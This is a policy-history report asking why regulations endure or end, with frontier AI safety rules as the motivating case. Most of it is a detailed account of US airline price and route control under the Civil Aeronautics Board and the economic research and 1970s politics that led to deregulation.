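# What makes AI safety rules last or come apart over decades

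## How regulations end and why some last

Some regulations last much longer than others. In October 1962 the United States Congress required drug makers to prove that a new medicine works before selling it, and that law is still in force more than sixty years later. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, after fifteen months. Each rule put burdens on a rich and inventive industry in the name of public safety. Political scientists and economists have studied why some rules last longer than others for about fifty years, mostly without AI in mind.

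The AI order was an early example of frontier AI safety rules, which are binding or voluntary requirements on developers of the most capable AI models, meant to prevent severe harm. They include duties to test models, write safety plans and report incidents, and the strictest versions also include a power to block a release. These rules are a kind of safety regulation, which covers all government rules that limit physical, health, environmental or systemic harm. Economic regulation, by contrast, is government control of prices, entry, and routes or services in an industry.

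The best-known collapse of regulation in American history, in transport and telecommunications from the 1970s on, involved economic regulation, meaning controls on prices and entry. Critics argued that these controls kept prices high in industries where firms could have competed. That argument does not apply as easily to rules on pollution or reactor safety, because pollution and reactor accidents harm people who took no part in any sale. Congress was adding health, safety and environmental rules in the same years that it began to dismantle the economic ones.

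### Eight ways for a rule to end

Repeal is the most visible end, but there are at least seven others.

- Repeal: those with authority over a rule withdraw it. The Twenty-First Amendment ended the national ban on alcohol in 1933.
- Sunset: the rule carries an end date and nobody renews it. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004.
- Preemption: a higher level of government overrides a lower one. In 1984 Congress took from local governments most of their power over basic cable television rates.
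- Court ruling: judges strike the rule down. In 1935 the Supreme Court threw out the industry codes of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a centrepiece of the New Deal.
- Reinterpretation: an agency reads an unchanged law in a new way. In the 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board began to admit new low-price airlines under a statute it had long used to keep them out.
- Weak enforcement: officials leave the rule unapplied. For generations Southern states kept Black citizens from voting in spite of the Fifteenth Amendment.
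- Lost funding: the legislature withholds the money that enforcement needs. In 2011 Congress left a light-bulb efficiency standard on the books and barred the Department of Energy from spending anything to enforce it.
- Outdated thresholds: a number in the rule stops fitting the world. Between 2009 and 2025 the federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour while consumer prices rose by roughly half.

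Erosion is when a rule loses force while its text stays the same, through reinterpretation, weak enforcement, lost funding or outdated thresholds. Several AI rules are vulnerable to outdated thresholds because they define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. An amendment can have much the same effect as erosion. *Undoing Past Policies*, by the political scientist Ragusa, describes how Republicans campaigned for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and failed in 2017, but did set the penalty for going without insurance at $0.

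### Who gains, who pays and who notices

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict who will fight over a rule. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* describes how, in the late 1970s, Wilson sent students to study regulatory agencies at work in order to test economists' theories that he thought were misguided. The main one was capture, the idea that a regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. The resulting 1980 book closes with a scheme that sorts policies by whether the benefits go to a small group or to people at large, and by who bears the costs. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching sheet.

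| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Spread out | River and harbour works |
| Entrepreneurial | Spread out | Concentrated | Closing loopholes |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Telecommunications |
| Majoritarian | Spread out | Spread out | Welfare increases |

The scheme rests on the cost of organising. Noll and Owen's *What Makes Reform Happen?* (1983) explains that lobbying and taking part in an agency's proceedings are expensive, so a few firms with a lot at stake will pay for them more readily than millions of people with a little at stake each. Price control that protects existing firms is client politics, because the firms gain a lot and each customer loses a little. Most safety regulation is entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies pay and the public gets a reduction in risk that it can hardly see. Frontier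 AI safety rules fit this category well, since only a handful of developers train the most capable models.

Since the 1970s, safety rules have generally been more durable than protective price controls, at least in the United States. Any account of why rules last has to explain this, because the politics of repeal would seem to make safety rules more fragile. Repeal reverses who gains and who loses from a rule. Ending a protective price control hurts a few firms and helps many customers slightly, so the firms fight it and the customers may not notice. Repealing a safety rule relieves a few firms and adds a small risk to everyone's life, and client politics of this kind tends to pass quietly.

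Policy feedback, in which a rule creates or weakens the groups that later defend or attack it, may partly explain why some regulations last and others end. Social Security is the standard example, since tens of millions of pensioners now support it. Noll and Owen give a less familiar example from pollution control. Established firms fiercely fought the environmental laws of the 1960s, but by the early 1980s some of the same firms opposed reforming them because the controls burdened new competitors more. Noll and Owen think both positions may have been rational. The initial costs of compliance were probably larger than the later benefit of keeping rivals out, but once a firm had paid those costs, only the benefit remained.

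A law can be cut back even when it has created beneficiaries who want to keep it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 paid large subsidies for clean energy, many of them in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely". Ragusa judged on such grounds that the law had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024. But in July 2025 that Congress ended or cut short many of the credits. Beneficiaries may offer a law little protection after only three years.

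A rule whose benefits are thinly spread needs another source of political support, and two sources recur in the literature. One is a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, and within a few years the state had rewritten its factory laws. Crises can also help end rules. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) studied the fights over Prohibition, the clause in a 1947 labour law that lets states forbid compulsory union membership, and the Affordable Care Act. They found that crisis-driven decision-making was one of the features all three shared. Support for ending Prohibition grew slowly through the 1920s, then rose sharply in the early 1930s, when the Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from a legal liquor trade look attractive.

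The other candidate is the policy entrepreneur, a person who uses their time and reputation to get an idea into law. Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book attacked the safety of American cars, played this role in the federal car safety law of 1966. Noll and Owen argue that an agency wholly dominated by its industry is a tempting target for a politician who owes that industry nothing, and that people the agency has hurt will support the attack without having to organise first. Policy entrepreneurs also find scholars useful because they can supply the analysis. Noll and Owen were writing just after a decade of such alliances and were hopeful about them, perhaps more hopeful than a longer view would justify.

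### How often agencies, programmes and laws end

Nobody has counted how often rules themselves end. The existing counts cover agencies, spending programmes and major laws, nearly all of them American and federal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, studied 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual, leaving out advisory bodies and some other types. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's own article prints 62. An earlier count by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended in about fifty years, which seemed to support the common belief that agencies last forever. Lewis points out that Kaufman looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, and so missed every agency that was created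 after 1923 and ended before 1973.

Lewis also estimated that an agency's risk of ending in any given year rises by about 67 percent when the president is from a different party than the one in office at its creation. Agencies created by statute face about half the risk of those created by executive action, since closing them takes an act of Congress and they are better able to win support on the congressional committees that authorise and fund them. Agencies fare worst when they were created under one party's unified control of government and the other party later gains unified control, which makes them about 20 percent less likely to reach their tenth year. The 2023 AI executive order was not an agency, but it was in a similar position. No statute required its AI reporting rules, and in its second year a president who opposed it took office with Congress on his side.

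The main study of how long spending programmes last is by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010), who followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, who also studies how reforms fare after enactment, told the Niskanen Center in an interview that they found a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or turning into something else in each of its first ten years. That compounds to a 34 to 40 percent chance over the decade.

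Landmark laws follow a similar pattern. *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (LegBranch, 2010) describes a paper in which Ragusa took a well-known list of the most important federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and tracked each one for formal repeals. The risk of repeal climbs for about ten years and then declines steadily. It peaks at about 13 percent per two-year Congress and falls to perhaps 3 percent after forty years, according to a summary of the paper by Good Authority, a political science site. The paper counts a law as repealed when Congress removes even one of its provisions, so these figures are not the risk of losing a whole law. Repeal of the entire Affordable Care Act, for example, was always much less likely than repeal of some part of it, which Ragusa put at between 52 and 69 percent, depending on who won the coming elections. Ragusa explained that these numbers were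 so high mainly because the law was so long, with an estimated 1,300 provisions.

The programme and law counts both show that the first decade is dangerous, and every frontier AI safety rule is still in it. It is less clear why the danger passes. Rules may become harder to remove as groups form around them. But the risk would also fall with age if some laws were weaker from the start, because the weak ones would end early and leave the stronger ones behind, even if no law had become stronger. Helping a young rule survive longer matters a great deal if rules entrench themselves over time, but its original design and support matter more if the weak ones are merely dropping out.

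Whether a law survives depends at least as much on who holds power as on the law's age. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) assembled major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found that they come in bursts, typically when a party returns to power after a long time in the minority and its members agree with one another. Tax laws and wartime laws are repealed most often. In a later essay, Ragusa adds that over a sixty-year period repeals were less likely to pass than any other kind of bill in the sample. Legislators can bargain over the content of a new law, but a repeal makes them choose between the existing law and whatever came before it, and the party that made the law will usually defend it regardless of its merits.

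Ragusa and Birkhead also found little sign that Congress repeals laws to fix real defects; party and ideology explained far more. The airline and trucking reforms look like exceptions, since academics criticized the regulations first and members of both parties then voted for reform, so it is worth looking closely at how they happened.

### What the counts miss

An agency can end while its work goes on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to carry out the commission's remaining functions, and Lewis notes that such transfers are usual. So the 59 percent figure overstates how much regulation disappeared. Repeal counts, however, understate the loss, because they miss cases where an agency stops inspecting, a budget shrinks or inflation reduces the real value of a fine. They would show the Fifteenth Amendment as continuously in force since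 1870, despite long periods of weak enforcement. There seems to be no comparable count of weakened rules, and one would be hard to make because someone would have to judge how much force each rule still had.

This report compares AI with seven older regulatory regimes: airline price control, trucking, drug approval, environmental rules on leaded petrol and greenhouse gases, banking, nuclear power, and research with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources). The set was chosen to cover a range of outcomes. Congress ended the controls on airlines and most of those on trucking. Drug approval has survived criticism. Banking rules have repeatedly tightened and loosened, and the scientists who had asked for restrictions on recombinant DNA research later supported relaxing them. The selection also favours regimes that left good records.

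Most of the cases are American and share the same Congress, courts and two-party system, so their lessons may not apply in the EU or China. There are also too few cases to prove a general theory, because the possible causes outnumber them. Anyone who picks famous regimes already knows how they turned out and overlooks the obscure ones that lapsed without a fight. Cases are more useful for showing how one event led to another and for disproving sweeping claims. For example, the drug law of 1962 is still in force, which shows that industry does not always wear down the rules that cost it money.

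## Airline price and route control, and the studies that condemned it

From 1938 to 1978 the federal government decided which airlines could fly between American states, which routes each could serve and what each could charge. Economists began to question these controls in the late 1940s, and by 1974 they had measured much of what the controls were costing travellers.

### From air mail to the Civil Aeronautics Board

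US airline routes grew out of air mail contracts. A 1925 law opened air mail to private companies through competitive bidding, and later amendments let the Post Office pay them more than it expected to earn in postage, so the contracts became a subsidy for young airlines. Around 1930 Postmaster General Walter Brown used the contracts to build up a few large carriers. Bailey explains in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that their routes followed the main railway lines, with United getting the east–west route through Chicago and Trans World Airlines the one through St. Louis. A Senate inquiry exposed Brown's favouritism, and in 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the contracts. But the four largest airlines still won about 61 percent of the route mileage in the next round of awards, and those awards later became permanent.

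The argument for further regulation came from the Depression, when several industries asked for protection from "destructive competition", in which too many weak firms supposedly cut prices and service until only a monopolist survives. Bluestone (1953) recalled in *The Problem of Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines* that the airlines, not the public, had pleaded for regulation. The airlines' spokesman told Congress that investors had lost half of the $125 million they had put into the industry. The Post Office warned that a licensing requirement would probably create monopolies, and the Department of Commerce was "unalterably opposed" to it in so young an industry. Congress nonetheless passed the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*. According to Levine, in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, Congress used a draft by a lawyer for the airlines' trade association. The new regulator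 was renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in a 1940 reorganisation.

A 1934 law had aimed to prevent excessive rates and profits. The 1938 act also let the regulator set minimum fares, and Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, see this as a shift from holding prices down to ensuring that airlines earned enough. The act also covered safety, but that work eventually moved to a separate agency, today's Federal Aviation Administration, and Congress left safety regulation in place when it ended the economic controls.

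### Certificates, routes and fares

To fly a route between states, an airline needed a certificate stating that "public convenience and necessity" required the service. Airlines already operating in 1938 received certificates for their existing routes. Sixteen of them became the trunk carriers, the big airlines that served the main long-distance routes. Any other airline had to persuade the Board that its service was needed, and from 1938 to 1976 the Board certified no new trunk carriers, although the industry grew more than a hundredfold. Mergers reduced the original sixteen to eleven.

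Sometimes the Board kept a newcomer out without ruling on its case. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly from coast to coast for $79. Levine, a lawyer at the Board at about that time, calculated with an airline economist that World would earn 30 to 40 percent on its investment with only two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full. The Board gave the application low priority for a hearing, then dismissed it under a rule that an application unheard for three years was moot. By 1976 the regular coast-to-coast fare was $174.

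An established airline that wanted to enter another's route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there. In 1958 one carrier had at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the hundred largest city pairs, and two carriers together had that share on another 57. The Board also used route awards to redistribute money among airlines. It gave lucrative routes to struggling airlines and offered the prospect of more to those that kept unprofitable services. Dam (1964), in *Book Review*, described the resulting certificates as a patchwork, with some requiring a stop between two cities and others forbidding one. From the 1940s the Board also licensed "local service" airlines, which flew subsidised routes to smaller towns and fed passengers to the trunk carriers.

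Fares followed no formula for most of this period. Airlines proposed general increases and the Board approved them, but it usually refused discounts on the grounds that they hurt competitors or favoured some passengers over others. It did not adopt a formal standard until an investigation that ran from 1970 to 1974. The Board then tied each fare to distance and the industry's average costs, assuming that planes flew 55 percent full and allowing a 12 percent return.

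The law did not let the Board limit how many flights an airline scheduled on a route it was certified to serve. Airlines that could not compete on price could therefore compete by scheduling more flights.

### Who defended the controls

The trunk airlines were the main defenders of regulation, and their unions also supported it. Pilots had negotiated a large share of the gains from bigger and faster aircraft, and later studies suggest that regulation raised airline wages by a modest 10 to 15 percent. Airport operators borrowed against long leases with the certified airlines, so they did not want those airlines to fail. Levine also counts aircraft manufacturers among the defenders, because they sold more planes when airlines flew too many flights.

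Small towns feared losing their service, and the industry encouraged the fear. In 1955 the head of the airlines' trade association and a colleague predicted that without entry controls the airlines would abandon some 500 cities and serve only the 50 most profitable city pairs. Levine disagreed, arguing that the trunk airlines served most of their cities because it was profitable. If the government wanted flights to Sidney, Montana, it could buy them by contract for less than it cost to restrict the whole market. But members of Congress had reason to prefer the existing arrangement, since it brought flights to their constituents through subsidies that were hard to trace. In 1976 opponents of deregulation chaired the most important committees in both houses.

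Travellers paid for all this and hardly protested. This was client politics, in James Q. Wilson's terms. Levine put the cost to the public at about $1.5 billion a year, and estimates ranged from $500 million to $3 billion. His figure comes to roughly $7 per American, too little to organise over. Most passengers had also never seen the lower fares they were missing. Levine himself thought people had learned at school that regulation protected them from greedy businessmen, so a dissatisfied passenger would ask for tougher regulators and would not think of asking for deregulation.

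### From too much competition to too little

Experts around 1950 did little to help travellers either, since many of them thought the airlines competed too hard. Bluestone, a government economist who had once worked for the Board, estimated that competition would waste at least $84 million in 1953. He sorted 291 stretches of route by traffic and looked at the share of seats filled on each. He calculated that on a route with 2,400 passengers a day, a single airline would typically fill 74 percent of its seats, while three airlines sharing the traffic would each fill only 66 percent. He concluded that the country needed less competition.

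Lucile Sheppard Keyes was an early critic of airline regulation. She examined the basic problems of aviation policy in *National Policy Toward Commercial Aviation* (1949) and two years later published a book on federal control of entry. In it she set out a theory of airline economics, traced how the 1938 act governed entry, and concluded that the industry could not reach its best efficiency under this kind of regulation. In 1955 the *Journal of Air Law and Commerce* printed another paper by Keyes on entry control, directly after the trade association's defence of the system.

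Richard Caves's *Air Transport and its Regulators* (1962) was the first full study of the industry to challenge the controls. If a large network cost less per passenger than a small one, competition might end in monopoly anyway, and there would be a case for controlling entry. Caves found no sign of such economies of scale, and no evidence of destructive competition before 1938. Airlines had low fixed costs and could sell their planes on a worldwide market, so society would lose little when one failed. Caves was milder than later critics about entry to particular routes, which he thought the Board had not seriously restricted since the mid-1950s, though it had kept new trunk airlines out.

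Kenneth Dam, a law professor, admired the book but thought some of its judgments rested on little data, especially those about what would happen without regulation. He wanted a control group, an unregulated but otherwise identical industry. He suggested that flights within a single state, such as those between San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego, might work. The airlines before 1938 would not, because they were immature and already under the Post Office's influence.

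### California as a natural experiment

State borders created a natural experiment in airline regulation, because they put similar airlines under very different rules without any researcher arranging it. The CAB's authority covered flights between states, so airlines that flew only within California were exempt. California's own commission had some authority over fares but exercised little control, and until 1965 it could not restrict entry. Interstate and California-only airlines flew in the same years, often with the same aircraft.

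Levine compared air fares in California and the East in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1965. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) flew passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $11.43 by propeller plane and $13.50 by jet, fares that the California Public Utilities Commission (1966) also recorded in a route decision. The lowest fare on federally regulated airlines from Boston to Washington was $24.65. That route was only 59 miles longer, so distance explains little of the gap. PSA charged about 3.4 cents a mile by propeller plane, while the eastern airlines charged about 6.2. Levine also argued that low fares and frequent flights had helped make the California route the busiest in the world.

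William Jordan extended the comparison in a 1970 book covering California's airlines from 1946 to 1965. He estimated that coach fares in the state's major markets were as much as 47 percent below what they would have been under CAB policies. The California airlines had lower costs because they fitted more seats into each plane, filled more of them and kept the planes in the air longer.

In *Book Reviews* (1971), Keyes examined several other differences that could have produced the gap. Aircraft types and trip lengths were fairly similar. Passenger deaths per mile were far higher on the California airlines, but 93 percent of the deaths came from one crash, by a company with half a percent of the group's traffic. Without that company, the California airlines had a much better safety record than the trunk carriers. The California airlines offered fewer comforts, which explained some of the saving.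 Their simple routes and small fleets also saved on staff and training in ways a national airline could not easily copy.

More worryingly, 14 of the 16 California airlines had stopped flying by the end of 1965, which might mean that their fares were too low to last. Jordan replied that two had survived on low fares and that some of the others had closed for reasons unrelated to economics. Two survivors are not many, but the continued success of PSA and Southwest Airlines is better evidence that low fares could last. Southwest began flying within Texas in 1971 and was soon profitable. By 1976 it charged $25 from Dallas to San Antonio during working hours and $15 on nights and weekends, while the federal fare was $37.

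The results might also have applied only to very busy routes. Theodore Keeler tested this in 1972 by estimating what flights of different lengths would cost under competition. His model predicted fares on the unregulated routes to within about 3 percent. On the regulated routes, he estimated that 1968 fares were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above competitive cost, with the largest margins generally on the longest trips. The GAO, the government's auditor, later found Keeler's assumptions and methods generally valid and used a modified version of them. The case against regulation remained weaker for small towns. Jordan expected medium-sized markets to get lower fares and plainer service from one or two airlines, but conceded that some of the smallest would need direct subsidies.

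Perhaps the clearest comparison, which needed no model, is between two fares for the same flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in January 1976. The fare was $22.50 within the California system. The CAB's fare, which applied to people who bought their tickets outside the state, was $44.

### Why high fares did not make airlines rich

The airlines did not earn the large rents (income above what a competitive market would pay) that would be expected if fares were so far above cost. Keyes noted that the trunk airlines' return averaged under 7 percent a year in the 1960s, below the Board's target of 10.5 percent.

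George Douglas and James Miller explained in a 1974 study where the money from higher fares went. Suppose a flight costs $3,000 to operate and has 100 seats. At a fare of $40, the airline breaks even with 75 passengers. If the regulator fixes the fare at $60, the same 75 passengers bring a profit of $1,500, and each airline on the route has reason to add flights to attract its rivals' customers. Most of the passengers on a new flight come from other flights, so the number on each plane falls until it reaches about 50 and the profit is gone. Passengers get more departures and more room, whether or not they would have chosen to pay for them.

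The model also implied that the Board could not restore profits by raising fares, because airlines would respond by adding still more flights. The Board tried raising fares at various times, and by the early 1970s average load factors had dropped below 50 percent for the first time under its control. Load factors understate the waste because they count only installed seats, and Levine observed that American airlines typically put about 250 seats in a DC-10 designed for about 350 people. A half-full DC-10 therefore carried little more than a third of the passengers it could have.

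Bluestone had observed the same problem of empty seats twenty years earlier and blamed competition. Douglas and Miller instead blamed competition under fixed prices, and evidence from California supports their explanation. Several airlines competed there in the early 1960s and still filled more than 71 percent of their seats, over 15 percentage points more than the trunk carriers, though heavy traffic must have helped.

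Jordan concluded that regulation protects producers by helping them form a cartel. Keyes accepted the data but not the generalisation. She argued that Congress had written the 1938 act to protect airline revenues, so its success in protecting them showed nothing about regulation in general. Her argument is a fair warning against using the airline studies to condemn rules written for other purposes, including safety rules.

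### A decade without reform

The basic facts were in print by 1965, but the controls, if anything, tightened afterwards. California gave its own commission power over entry that year. In the early 1970s the CAB stopped considering applications for new routes, and its fare investigation ended with a firmer method for controlling prices. Some of the delay may reflect gaps in the evidence, since Jordan, Keeler, and Douglas and Miller answered objections that were still open in 1965. Another obstacle, which Dam had noticed, was that nearly all the legal criticism of the Board concerned its procedures, such as the quality of its members and the clarity of its standards, and few critics asked whether it had a job worth doing.

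Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, called the evidence against the regime "nearly overwhelming" and noted that proposals for major change went back to 1951. In the spring of 1976, after widely noticed Senate hearings and with President Gerald Ford's reform bill before Congress, he still predicted only that the Board would become a little tougher on fare increases and a little more willing to let some airlines expand. Congress voted to end the controls two and a half years later.

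## How economic research became airline deregulation

The economists who condemned airline regulation could not end it themselves. Between 1974 and 1978, a Senate subcommittee, the staffs of two presidents and finally the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) took up their findings. Some of the researchers moved from universities into the offices that set policy. Inflation and luck also helped them.

### Economists in Washington

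The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published Douglas and Miller's 1974 study of how fixed fares led to empty seats. It was part of a programme on economic regulation that the Ford Foundation had supported since the late 1960s. Because a charitable foundation had nothing to gain from lower air fares, airlines probably found the work harder to dismiss as lobbying. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a more conservative institute with many corporate donors, mattered somewhat later. It started a magazine called *Regulation* in 1977 and gave a post to a former transport official who was testifying in favour of airline reform.

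By then several researchers had government jobs. James Miller worked at the Department of Transportation and then at President Gerald Ford's Council of Economic Advisers, and George Douglas also joined the administration. In *Interview with Stephen Breyer* (2009), Breyer described a group of people from both parties, in the White House and the agencies, who wanted less regulation and whose "headquarters" was Brookings.

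An essay from the Hoover Institution uses the airline case to argue that reformers need ideas "on the shelf". It draws on the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who observed that politicians facing an urgent problem choose among existing proposals because they have no time to develop new ones. In the airline case, that problem was inflation. Consumer prices rose about 11 percent in 1974, after oil exporters raised the price of crude and President Richard Nixon's wage and price controls failed.

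The Board was meanwhile trying to keep fares up. It let rival airlines agree to limit the seats they offered on a route, and by 1975 such agreements covered 29 percent of the three largest airlines' traffic. Ending the controls was expected to lower prices at almost no cost to the budget. John Robson, whom Ford made chairman of the Board in 1975, later said he had reasoned similarly. He expected the government to have no money for new programmes, but airline deregulation was already under discussion, and he saw it as a rare chance to change something important.

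### Kennedy looks for a subject

Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts, chaired an obscure subcommittee on administrative practice and wanted to make it more prominent. He hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard professor of antitrust and administrative law who later joined the Supreme Court. Breyer gave him a memo listing several possible subjects for the subcommittee, including illegal campaign contributions by airlines.

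Breyer thought consumers would gain more from trucking reform than from airline reform, but airlines lost their controls first because reforming them looked easier. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, would have fought trucking reform, and Senator Howard Cannon, who regarded all transport as his territory, would never have let another committee take it up. Airlines also interested the public more, and the subject suited Kennedy's politics. He had noticed that Jimmy Carter, then governor of Georgia, was getting a good response to speeches about too much government.

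The first hearing came about by chance. In the autumn of 1974, Breyer and another Kennedy aide, Thomas Susman, read that the transportation secretary would go from a White House meeting on inflation to a meeting with airline executives about keeping fares up. They walked in and listened. Kennedy then called Freddie Laker as a witness. Laker was a British charter operator who wanted to fly passengers across the Atlantic for about $90, and he blamed his troubles on "PanAmania", his word for official devotion to Pan American.

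In *Persuade, Don't Trade*, Susman (2011) recalled a letter from Cannon telling Kennedy that he had no jurisdiction and that his inquiry would put Pan Am out of business. A transport official gave Breyer the same warning. Kennedy asked Breyer whether a hearing would bankrupt the airline, and went ahead when Breyer said it would not. Cannon also chaired the committee that controlled Senate budgets, and he later approved the money for Kennedy's main hearings, which Breyer suspected he did without ever reading the memo explaining what they were for.

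### Three questions

The main hearings opened in February 1975, after about two months of preparation. Breyer compared them to theatre, with extensive research behind every question. His staff had found stories that would easily have made headlines, such as a dog that came off a plane frozen, but he limited such complaints to one day. He used the other days to explain how the Board set fares and awarded routes. Bailey summarizes the hearings as three questions: whether fares were too high, whether the Board had blocked new airlines, and whether reform would hurt small communities.

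To answer the first question, the staff updated the comparison between California and the East that Levine had made ten years earlier. The two airlines they compared both flew the Boeing 727-200.

| | San Francisco–Los Angeles (PSA) | Boston–Washington (American) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 338 miles | 399 miles |
| Fare in 1974 | $18.75 | $41.67 |
| Seats on the plane | 158 | 121 |
| Share of seats filled | 60 percent | 55 percent |
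| Passengers per flight | about 95 | about 67 |

Carrying more passengers per flight explains an estimated $12.42, or 54 percent, of the $22.92 gap. American's 67 or so passengers paid about $2,773 in total. If about 95 people had shared that sum, as on a PSA flight, each would have paid $29.25. Of the $12.42 saving, $8.95 comes from installing more seats and only $3.47 from filling 60 percent of them instead of 55 percent. The true saving would be slightly smaller, because each extra passenger adds a little to the cost of a flight. The longer distance explains at most another $3.38, which leaves about $7 for everything else, such as plainer service and planes that spent more of the day in the air.

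The staff also tested other explanations. Heavier traffic could not explain why the western route was cheaper, because it had about 915,000 passengers a year and the eastern route had 981,000. Data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, showed no increase in costs from eastern weather. Kennedy's subcommittee then asked the airlines' own trade association, the Air Transport Association, to explain the difference. On most of the routes it examined, the regulated fare was $20 to $30 higher, and the association could explain only about $6 of the difference.

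Fuller planes explained half the gap, but that would not have helped the Board's case, because Douglas and Miller had argued that fixed fares were why regulated planes flew so empty. A passenger could reasonably prefer an empty middle seat, but regulated airlines didn't offer the choice of a crowded plane at half the price.

The second question was easier to answer, because the Board had certified no new trunk airline since 1938 and had stopped considering applications for new routes. When Kennedy asked the acting chairman, Richard O'Melia, to justify the freeze on routes, O'Melia replied that it had ended. Breyer dates the beginning of deregulation to that reply. The reply was at least an early sign that the Board would not defend its policy in public.

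The third question, whether some places would lose air service, was the most dangerous politically. The Air Transport Association predicted that reform would eliminate 272 nonstop routes flown by the trunk airlines and 826 subsidised regional routes, while federal subsidies would rise from $70 million a year to more than $1 billion. Breyer's staff replied that profitable routes did little to support unprofitable ones, so competition would eliminate little service. Members of Congress were not fully convinced, and the eventual law kept subsidies for small communities.

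The association had also damaged its credibility. In 1974 its president told Congress that a bill to relax the rules on charter flights would be the beginning of the end for the national air system. The bill failed, but the Board relaxed the rules anyway, and by 1976 the largest beneficiary was United, a member of the association.

At first, Breyer hoped only to get the Board to start listening to the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers, not to abolish it. He spent the summer of 1975 writing a report of about 300 pages and sent it out for comment. He admitted that it was "really a brief", but it gave the arguments on both sides, and reformers in the next two administrations could use it without repeating the work.

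### Doubters inside the Board

The Board had critics on its own staff. Michael Roach, a lawyer who worked there from 1967 to 1974, once had to write the Board's reasons for giving a route to an airline. He had been told only which airline had won, so he made up the reasons, and the Board published them without changing a word. The experience turned him against regulation.

Roy Pulsifer, an assistant director in the office that handled route certificates, reached the same position by reading economics. In 1975 the Board asked him to study its performance. He chose three colleagues and Lucile Keyes, who had been criticising the entry controls since 1949. In July they recommended that Congress remove all restrictions on entry, exit and fares within three to five years. Few agencies have published an argument for giving up most of their own work. The study made it hard for the airlines to claim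 that only professors with no industry experience wanted reform.

Noll and Owen describe the Pulsifer study as a blueprint for the Board's change of direction and stress that the change began before the Board's most famous reformers arrived. Under Robson's chairmanship, the Board approved some discount fares and more charter flights in 1976, and it asked Congress to deregulate air cargo completely. Breyer thought Robson was too timid and had "missed his chance". Both views may be right, since Robson went further than any earlier chairman but left most of the controls in place.

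### An unlikely coalition

Kennedy's first witness in February 1975 was John Barnum, the acting transportation secretary in a Republican administration. In a talk published by FindLaw as *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998), Barnum recalled that President Ford had to approve the appearance because Ford did not want to offend Cannon, an old friend. Barnum and Breyer wrote both the questions and the answers the night before. When Kennedy began to quarrel with one of the answers, Breyer poked him and whispered, "That's the right answer, Senator. Ask the next question."

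Ford's officials wanted less government, while Kennedy wanted lower prices. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, wanted to abolish the Board because he thought the airlines had captured it. Conservatives such as Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina also joined. In *Interview 2 with Stephen Breyer*, Breyer (2010) said that Kennedy deliberately let opponents share the credit, reasoning that a success would bring enough credit for everyone. Because witnesses from both left and right criticised the Board, the airlines seemed to be its only supporters.

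Schiller (2020), in *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation*, argues that the left of the 1960s supplied much of the critique behind deregulation, which historians often trace to free-market economists and the political right. Radical writers of that decade distrusted bureaucracies and believed that agencies served the businesses they were supposed to control. The historian Gabriel Kolko, for example, argued that the railways had benefited from federal regulation. In 1973 Nader and Mark Green attacked economic regulation in a *Yale Law Journal* article subtitled "Uncle Sam the Monopoly Man". Schiller also notes that the economist Alfred Kahn, who would soon run the Board, cited Kolko and Nader in his textbook on regulation, and that Breyer cited them in his own work.

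These citations show that the reformers had read the left's books, but not that the books changed their minds. Keyes had made the economic case in 1949, before any of these works appeared. Schiller's account better explains why liberal Democrats could support deregulation without feeling that they had changed sides. The coalition against the CAB could not easily have turned against the FAA as well. Nader believed that industry had captured safety and pollution regulators too, but he mostly wanted stricter rules from them.

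Scandal may have brought the Board more attention than its fare formula did. In February and March 1975, newspapers reported on illegal political gifts by airlines and on a suicide note in which the Board's enforcement chief accused its former chairman of blocking an investigation. Breyer remembered the first day of the hearings making the front page of the *New York Times*. According to Schiller's notes, that story ran on page 61, and the front-page story came in June, when the paper reported on a draft of the subcommittee's findings.

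The airlines were also divided. According to the Hoover Institution essay, United, the largest airline, endorsed deregulation in 1975, complaining that the Board had given it almost no new routes for eight years. Barnum remembered United's president only as "eventually less adamant", so the company's shift may have been slower and less complete than that. Other airlines also had reasons to leave the cartel. Pan Am, which flew mainly abroad, wanted domestic routes, and Northwest's costs were so low that it could break even with 43 percent of its seats filled, against 59 percent for United. American, Eastern, TWA and Delta stayed firmly opposed, as did the unions, although the pilots' union had no full-time lobbyist.

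### Kahn loosens the rules

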